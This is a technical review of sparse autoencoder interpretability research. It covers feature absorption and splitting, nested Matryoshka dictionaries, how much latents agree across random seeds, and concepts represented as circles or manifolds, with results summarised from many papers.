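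The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the direction of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So latents in the large dictionary are approximately sums of latents from a small one.

This decomposition doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" out of these parts. A meta-SAE could rebuild the nine colour-and-shape latents exactly from six meta-latents, used two at a time, and so recover the colours and shapes. That would be correct in the example, which stipulates six features. But another network might use the same nine directions for nine separate features, with "blue square" close to "blue circle" only because both have similar effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation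 for why related latents cluster. The meta-SAE would return the same six parts for this network, and they would be wrong. Only evidence beyond the directions could distinguish the two cases, and Shi and colleagues note that the experiment tested neither activations nor interventions.

The meta-SAE has a sparsity constraint, so the objection that sparsity makes large dictionaries combine features could apply to it too. Researchers also choose its size. If it had 49,152 meta-latents, it could give every latent its own entry, and "Einstein" would count as atomic. With 2,304, it leaves almost 45% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

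The experiment undermines the idea that the latents of a larger dictionary are automatically more fundamental. It doesn't show that the smaller pieces are the network's own units, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods identify neither canonical units nor the right dictionary size for a given task.

### Latents with holes

In the seven-latent dictionary above, "blue" did not activate on blue squares, which is another case of absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in SAEs for real language models. They studied the first letter of a word because it is easy to check. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name first letters, trained probes to read the letter from the model's activations, and looked for latents that tracked the same information.

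A Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents contained one that seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", while another latent, which responded to variants of "short", did. This second latent's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

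Chanin and colleagues then removed the "short" latent's contribution. The model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, dropped by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they first took the S direction out of the latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The network evidently used the information that "short" begins with S, which the dictionary included in the latent for "short".

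A sparse autoencoder with four latents, trained on four artificial features, recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent did not activate whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents did not change.

Shi and colleagues give the algebra. Take a parent and a child feature with perpendicular directions, both at strength 1, and add a fraction δ of the parent's direction to the child's latent. If the parent's latent is correspondingly less active when the child is present, reconstruction stays exact for every δ from 0 to 1. The total strength on such an input is 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption reduces the penalty. (Unlike the labrador example, this version lets the latent's direction grow longer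 than one.)

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of up to about 0.35. The rate counts the words for which the probe gives the right letter, none of the letter's latents activate, and one other latent clearly carries the letter information. They think this underestimates absorption, because several latents can share the absorbed information. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the measure relies on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. The measure also covers only spelling and fails in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to a different token.

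Absorption is worse than plain splitting for anyone searching an inventory for harmful features, because a latent labelled "deception" could look complete and still miss some cases of deception. When a base64 feature splits into three latents, all three appear as entries in the inventory.

A smaller dictionary replaces this distortion with another, called hedging. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together. Shi and colleagues point out that even this isn't always a mistake, because the network itself may have merged the features.

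The sparsity penalty can also remove specific concepts when the dictionary size stays the same. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active, and each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. In a simple version of the loss, each active latent adds λ to the error. One shared latent leaves an error of kα², so its loss is λ + kα², while k separate latents leave no error and have a loss of kλ. The shared latent has the lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), which is the boundary that *HiPACE* (2026) derives. For three fruits and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. If λ is above that, the inventory has "fruit" but no "apple", "banana" or "pear". *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general concept displaces the specific ones.

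### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) try to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. In the main experiment it had 65,536 latents, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

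The extra terms penalize absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one, with perpendicular directions and strengths of 1. On the word "short", if nothing else in the first group is active, that group's squared error is 2 when the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 when it is active. An ordinary SAE has no such term, so the "short" latent can compensate for the inactive "starts with S" latent without increasing the loss.

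Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

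They also looked at individual latents in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on either name, and each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the names, but its general latent for female words still activated on them.

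Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. They had done best on two tests of how cleanly a dictionary isolates a concept, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) recommends against using either test. Shi and colleagues report that on one of them, a dictionary made of true directions with exact strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The benchmark paper did not examine the absorption measure, so the Matryoshka SAEs keep their advantage there, with the limits already described. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear gain on a chess model, where the Matryoshka SAE did somewhat worse when many latents were active.

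The inventory still depends on dictionary size when dictionaries are nested, because the researcher has to choose several sizes. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption increased. Using ten reduced it slightly, but the reconstructions preserved less of the model's performance and the latents were harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues add that nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the network uses one. Nesting does improve the relation between levels, because a general latent can survive as the dictionary grows. It also makes combined latents less common, though it does not eliminate them. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the directions of a Matryoshka SAE, against 55% for a BatchTopK SAE.

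*Tree SAE* (2026) takes another approach and learns pairs of parent and child latents directly. The parent must be active whenever the child is, and the pair must also meet a condition on reconstruction. Without the second condition, a latent that was active on nearly every token would be the parent of almost everything. A strict tree still has no good place for "blue square", which belongs under both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had already observed that latents merge as well as split when a dictionary grows.

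### Dogs and greyhounds

Feature splitting may be harmless. English has words for both "dog" and "greyhound", and neither is the more correct concept. Chanin and colleagues found one dictionary with separate latents for words beginning with a capital "L" and words beginning with a lowercase "l". They did not consider this a problem, because both latents were easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful. Zhang and Wang likewise hold that one can judge whether a latent represents a single concept only after fixing the level of detail. For example, a list of species would have one entry for dogs, while a list of breeds would have many.

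*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the inputs that activate a broad latent are approximately the union of the inputs that activate several narrower ones, and the narrower sets do not overlap. Anyone who knows which narrow latents belong together can therefore reconstruct the broad category.

Unlike a taxonomy, an ordinary SAE does not record which of its entries belong together. It may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour. The lack of a punctuation latent is not evidence that the network lacks the concept, because an optimal dictionary of the kind Dorrell studies could not include one alongside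 the narrower latents.

Absorption fits the comparison less well. Dorrell describes it as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "not one of the others". The resulting list might contain "greyhound", "labrador" and "dog of any other breed". The meaning of the last entry changes whenever a larger dictionary adds another breed, so its boundary depends on the dictionary size at least as much as on the network.

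Some splits are also better supported than others. The distinction between letters and digits in base64 corresponds to different predictions about the next token. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small represents the order of two names in a sentence. There are only two possible orders, but their dictionary spread this information over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the network.

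Even a well-supported taxonomy would not be canonical in the sense of Leask and colleagues, because canonical units must be atomic and "greyhound" already includes "dog". An atomic list would instead contain "dog" and whatever distinguishes greyhounds from other dogs, which together make up "greyhound". Bussmann and colleagues built artificial activations by adding each child concept's direction to its parent's, and a Matryoshka SAE came close to recovering an atomic list from them. In a language model, the difference between a greyhound and other dogs may be a unit that the network uses, or it may only be what remains when a researcher subtracts "dog" from "greyhound".

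## How the inventory changes with the random seed

Someone who prefers a list of breeds to a list of species can train a larger dictionary, but nobody has a comparable reason to prefer one random seed to another. The seed fixes an SAE's starting weights, which training then adjusts step by step to lower the loss. The loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so two runs with the same data, dictionary size and settings can reach different solutions. If a network has one correct list of features and training finds it, every seed should produce the same list.

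### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their weights, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Any comparison between runs has to begin by pairing up their latents.

One method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour, the latent in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity to it. Several latents may then have the same partner. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to latents B1 and B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.4. Both are paired with B1, for an average similarity of 0.85, and B2 has no partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and the average drops to 0.65.

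On real dictionaries, the choice between nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm matters little. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used nearest neighbours and obtained almost the same matches with the Hungarian algorithm.

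How the similarities are summarized matters more. Song and colleagues average their absolute values over all pairs, while Paulo and Belrose count the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance.

Suppose a dictionary has ten latents. Six have a partner in the other run at a similarity of 0.95, and the best match for each of the other four is only 0.55. The average similarity is 0.79, even though four latents have no counterpart. It would also be 0.79 if all ten latents had a counterpart at that similarity. The threshold hides differences too, because it treats a similarity of 0.69 the same as one of 0.05.

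### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a block of neurons in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A latent counted as shared if it matched the same latent in the other SAE when compared by encoder weights and by decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, 30% did.

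Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for nine in all. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58 to the eighth power). So some latents recur far more reliably than others. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

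Some unshared latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that occurred in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short character sequences inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses interpretable latents that another run would find. They would treat an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses.

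Song and colleagues are more hopeful. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had 16,384 latents and reached an average similarity of 0.80. They chose the training setting with the highest consistency across three runs, so 0.80 shows what is attainable rather than what is typical. This average implies only that at least a third of the pairs exceed 0.7, since the rest could all fall just short if that third matched perfectly. About 83% of pairs were above 0.58. A language model rated the descriptions in those pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning, compared with 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. The 127 rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most common averaged 0.96.

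Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. When latents change from run to run, researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch and can't easily replicate an explanation built from one run's latents. Song and colleagues argue that even if a dictionary is only a pragmatic decomposition, it is more useful when its parts are stable. That is a good reason to measure consistency whether or not a canonical list exists, so high consistency would not prove that one does.

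### What else changes the overlap

The 42% and 0.80 figures are different summary statistics, and the SAEs behind one differed from those behind the other in dictionary size, amount of training and the part of the network they were trained on. Each of these factors can change the overlap between two runs, even when the runs differ only in their seed.

A smaller share of latents recurs across seeds in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs of the same size and found counterparts for 91.8% of latents at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. (The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents.) The number of matched latents still rose, from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, so the larger dictionaries contained more reproducible latents as well as many more that did not recur. Dictionary size also helps to explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues found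 on GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose point out that such high figures came from smaller dictionaries, and from SAEs that penalised total activation strength instead of using TopK.

The number of reproducible latents may stop growing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. In a transcoder with a million latents trained on Google's Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 latents recurred under another seed. For most training settings, more than half of the recurring latents corresponded to the model's own neurons, of which the layer has 20,480 when positive and negative outputs are counted separately. These neurons are part of the network rather than the dictionary, so they are the same in every run, and a researcher could read them directly without training a transcoder.

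Longer training increases the overlap but does not make it complete. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of a TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and found that the share of latents that almost never recurred dropped early and then levelled off at about 8%.

The next table shows the effect of SAE type. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all the SAEs in it on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

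| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at most 5% of other runs | Latents in at least 95% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Increasing the number of active latents makes a TopK SAE more accurate but less reproducible. The SAE with a strength penalty is the most reproducible and the least accurate. However, the JumpReLU SAE reconstructs as well as the last TopK SAE and has only about a third as many latents that almost never recur, so greater accuracy does not always reduce reproducibility.

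Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less reproducible than those with a strength penalty, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, do not resolve this conflict but mention that different numbers of dead latents, which never activate, may explain part of it. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the SAE with a strength penalty had many latents that rarely activated, and these lowered its average reproducibility. The result therefore also depends on whether the comparison includes such latents.

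The training objective also affects how much the inventory changes with the seed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained some SAEs on GPT-2 Small to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs learned quite different latents under different seeds, while ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. Apparently many dictionaries can support the same predictions. Adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers made the latents similar across seeds again.

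### Ninety-six runs

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent in one has a counterpart in the other. To estimate how often each latent recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 64 latents active at a time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7.

The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. The paper emphasises these two groups, but the remaining 38% fell between them. Paulo and Belrose found that a much larger share, 35%, appeared in only one of nine runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries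 half as large and required only the decoder directions to agree for a match.

Stable latents often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while many unstable ones respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell whether a latent was stable or unstable from the description alone in 88 of 100 cases.

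Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting some of each to zero and measuring the harm to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing stable latents still did much more harm on both measures.

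The masking test measures average damage, so it is a poor guide to rare latents. A latent active on one token in 100,000 can barely change the average loss, even if it determines the model's output on that token. Someone searching for a rare but dangerous behaviour therefore could not dismiss unstable latents based on this test.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs rarely match individually, but as a group they occupy a similar subspace (all the vectors that can be built from their directions). The main directions of the unstable group in one run captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. This suggests that different runs learn the same subspace but divide it into different latents, much as two different pairs of directions can span the same plane.

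In an experiment on artificial data, researchers created 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general position and 20 in a single plane. Separately trained SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly every time. They also found the region containing the other 20, but the latents for those directions recurred in only about a quarter of the runs.

In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents are much less confined. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they mainly occupy, is 59 to 65% of the available 768, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture almost 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have found one mechanism that can produce instability but have not shown that it explains every unstable latent.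 Concepts that lie on curves are another possible cause, because many sets of directions can approximate a curve.

The most useful control was an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on its activations had few latents that were stable across seeds, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Comparing latents across seeds can therefore show a difference between trained and untrained networks that description scores can miss.

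### Crowded and isolated latents

Training dozens of SAEs to find out which latents recur takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict this from a single run. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M under three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a counterpart in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither, and set the rest aside.

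The best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, the latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Using activation frequency instead picked out the stable latent only 61% of the time, while combining crowding, frequency and four other statistics raised this to 87%.

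In real dictionaries, crowded latents are more likely to recur, the reverse of what Lim and colleagues had expected. It had seemed to them that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. This reasoning is close to the subspace explanation, and it fits the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, where the true directions that SAEs failed to recover consistently were the 20 crowded into a plane.

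The subspace explanation could still account for this if the matches were accidental. At a threshold of 0.7, two directions match when the angle between them is less than about 46 degrees. If both runs fill the same region with many latents, almost any latent there might match one from the other run that represents something else.

Lim and colleagues checked whether the matches were accidental by comparing when matched latents were active. The activations of stable latents and their partners had a median correlation of about 0.90, whereas the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The agreement was highest for the most crowded latents, which accidental matching would not produce. When they rotated one dictionary at random, which preserved the crowding within it but destroyed its relation to the other, crowding no longer predicted anything.

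So crowding alone does not make latents unstable, and the plane full of directions is a poor model of a typical crowded region. But the activation test covered only latents that recur, so the others may still be different ways of dividing the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that always attract many latents, and that isolated latents are more often accidents of the starting weights.

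Feature splitting may contribute too, since it tends to produce latents that point in similar directions. If different runs split the same broad latent in the same way, the narrower latents will be both close together and stable across seeds. A latent could then recur under every seed and still disappear when a researcher changes the dictionary size.

The number of latents active at a time again strongly affected the share that were stable. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active and 56% with 128, but only 3.4% with 256, which is half the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M's activations. Most latents in the dictionary with 256 active were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

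All the runs in this study received the data in the same order, as in the studies by Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Two research groups working independently might therefore agree less than these figures suggest.

### Making runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the disagreement between runs by restricting a dictionary's directions. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations or, to save computation, of cluster centres that summarise them. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On the image model DINOv2, relaxed archetypal SAEs had an average similarity of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs, and explained almost as much variance (89.3% against 89.5%).

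Brzozowski and Chung found another reason for the agreement. Every archetypal run used the same cluster centres as its initial dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training started. The ordinary SAEs began from different random weights. To separate the effect of the shared starting point from that of the archetypal restriction, they trained ordinary TopK SAEs, which lack the restriction, from the same cluster centres. The table shows the distance between runs, which is one minus the average similarity.

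| SAE in Brzozowski and Chung | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When runs shared a starting point, ordinary SAEs agreed even more closely than archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different starting dictionaries. Over 50 million tokens, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance for ordinary TopK SAEs fell to about 0.17. This test used distances to nearest neighbours, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (convergence from different starting points). The archetypal restriction slowed stabilisation.

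These experiments covered one class of images, rabbits, and one layer of a small language model, so the restriction may still help elsewhere. Fel and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on agreement between runs, in which they made collages of four objects each and checked whether individual latents could detect the objects. Archetypal SAEs were right in 94 to 96% of cases, compared with 80 to 83% for standard SAEs. Because the researchers knew which objects were in each picture, this result is more direct evidence of correctness than similarity between dictionaries. However, they had also set the dictionary size to the exact number of objects.

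Shared starting weights can distort other comparisons too. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs, which put the most useful latents first, on two different collections of text. Dictionaries trained from the same seed had an average similarity of about 0.8 despite the different data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had hardly moved from their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which may have inflated an earlier study's matches between neighbouring layers.

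On Gemma-2-2B, ordering the latents improved agreement between seeds for roughly the first thousand of 4,096, compared with a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen cut-offs, but reduced it for the later latents and for the dictionary as a whole. Ordering may still be worthwhile for someone who needs only the most important latents.

Another method does increase agreement between runs with different starting weights. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung require the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1. The encoder then recovers the strength that the decoder wrote, at least when the latent is active alone and the offsets are zero. In an ordinary SAE, many latents have a product near zero, and Brzozowski and Chung believe these latents are artefacts. The requirement also improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead latents. It doesn't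 specify which concepts the dictionary should contain, so the added agreement is less likely to come from a built-in assumption about them.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on two of four benchmark tests and slightly worse on the other two. During the brief training, however, some latents moved towards directions that recurred less often, which we would not expect if those directions were only noise.

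Pooling can also produce a longer list instead of a more stable one. A researcher who kept every distinct latent would include the Supreme Court citations that only one run had found, but would also include many entries that nobody could reproduce. The longer list is better if a missing entry would do more harm than a spurious one.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have disagreed. A method that returned the same fixed list every time would agree perfectly, whatever the network. Archetypal SAEs fail this condition when their runs share a start. Ordinary SAEs with random starts meet it, at least for the effect of the starting weights, and results on the untrained GPT-2 show that their agreement is not automatic.

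A restriction on the dictionary can also make runs agree by choosing among equally good answers. Suppose that two pairs of directions in a plane reconstruct the data equally well, and a researcher adds a rule that always selects the first pair. Every run will now return the first pair, even though the second fits just as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this danger for ordered SAEs, because the wrong order could suppress equally valid alternatives. Agreement under a restriction counts in favour of the result only if there is independent evidence for the restriction, for example from tests on data with known features.

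Even without any such rule, inventories from different seeds can contain the same mistake, such as Dorrell's "dog" latent that does not activate for labradors, and running more seeds would only repeat it.

Two runs can also disagree and both be accurate. If a network represents more concepts than a dictionary has latents, each run must leave some out, and different runs may leave out different ones. Uncommon concepts are the most likely to be left out, which is consistent with the lower similarity that Song and colleagues found for rare latents. A latent that appears in one run out of nine may represent a real feature that the other eight left out. Anyone using dictionaries to look for a rare danger would do better to search all the latents from several runs than to search only the latents the runs share.

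A close match in direction also doesn't ensure that two latents have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched pairs by removing each latent's contribution and comparing the effects on the network's output. On DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6. Lim and colleagues similarly caution that their own matched latents respond to the same inputs but may play different causal roles.

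## Concepts that lie on curves or in subspaces

Each entry in the dictionaries compared so far is a single direction with a strength, but some concepts have more structure. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, and colours vary in both hue and lightness. If a network represents such a concept as a circle or a surface, an SAE has to cover it with several latents, and two SAEs may use different latents without either misrepresenting the network.

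### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to distinguish such a feature from several one-dimensional features that share a plane. Under their definition, a feature is reducible if, for some choice of axes, it splits into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle doesn't split in either way. A point on it has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. When one is 0, the other must be 1 or −1, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

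To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group produced a circle with the days of the week in order. Other groups produced circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Because real data fit the definition only approximately, the researchers scored 1,000 groups on how far each was from being reducible. The weekdays ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

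They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the other day's answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 got only 8 prompts right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

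### Capture and tiling

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear representation hypothesis from directions to manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces in activation space. In this model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds active on that input. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a ray.

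An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The number of latents in the group can't exceed the dimension of the subspace containing the manifold. For a circle, the limit is two latents because the circle lies in a plane, even though a single angle locates each point on it. Two latents are enough for a circle around the origin only if their activations can be negative, which many SAEs forbid.

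The alternative is tiling, in which each latent covers part of the manifold. For example, an SAE could cover a circle of radius 1 with eight latents, spaced 45° apart starting at 0°, and use one at a time. A point at 10° activates the latent at 0° with a strength of cos 10°, or 0.98, leaving an error of length sin 10°, or 0.17. If the data is spread evenly around the circle, the squared error averages 0.050.

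Now turn all eight latents by 20°. The point at 10° activates the latent at 20° instead, with the same strength and the same error. Some other points do better than before and some do worse, but the average squared error is still 0.050, and the average strength has not changed either. With n evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is

½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

which does not depend on how far the set is turned. Every rotation by less than 360°/n gives a different dictionary that fits equally well. The data determine the circle, but the individual latents are arbitrary.

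Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason SAEs with different seeds disagree. But a circle can explain only part of the disagreement. With eight latents in each dictionary, every latent in one is within 22.5° of a latent in the other, a similarity of at least 0.92. The usual threshold of 0.7 would count all of them as matches, although two latents 22.5° apart share only a third of the arc they cover together. Latents with no close counterpart in another run need a different explanation, perhaps a manifold that extends through many more dimensions.

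### Dilution

The eight latents divide the circle into separate arcs, a form of tiling that Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group accounts for the whole. They distinguish these cases with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

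exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, given the state of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

| | Latents in the group | Active at one point | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the dimensions spanned | all of them | positive |
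| Shattering | many more | one or a few | negative |
| Dilution | many more | several, in overlapping sets | mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error leads to capture if the dictionary already contains k latents that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, every pair of latents has a similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the encoder is an idealised one. For a circle, k is 2, so the similarity must be below 1/3. Neighbouring latents in the eight-latent example have a similarity of 0.71, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary that tiles a circle this way.

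They tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, disks and line segments. Each 128-dimensional activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25. Capture was best with about four active latents and worse with fewer or more, with dilution occurring when many were active. Even the best setting did not reach full capture, because four of these shapes span ten or eleven dimensions on average, which four latents cannot cover.

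Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in five types of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding latents to a group kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when the group had well over as many latents as the manifold spans dimensions. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and were active on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Individual latents from different SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs' codes arranged the points on any one manifold in much the same way. This resembles the reproducible subspaces found across seeds.

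### Reassembling the pieces

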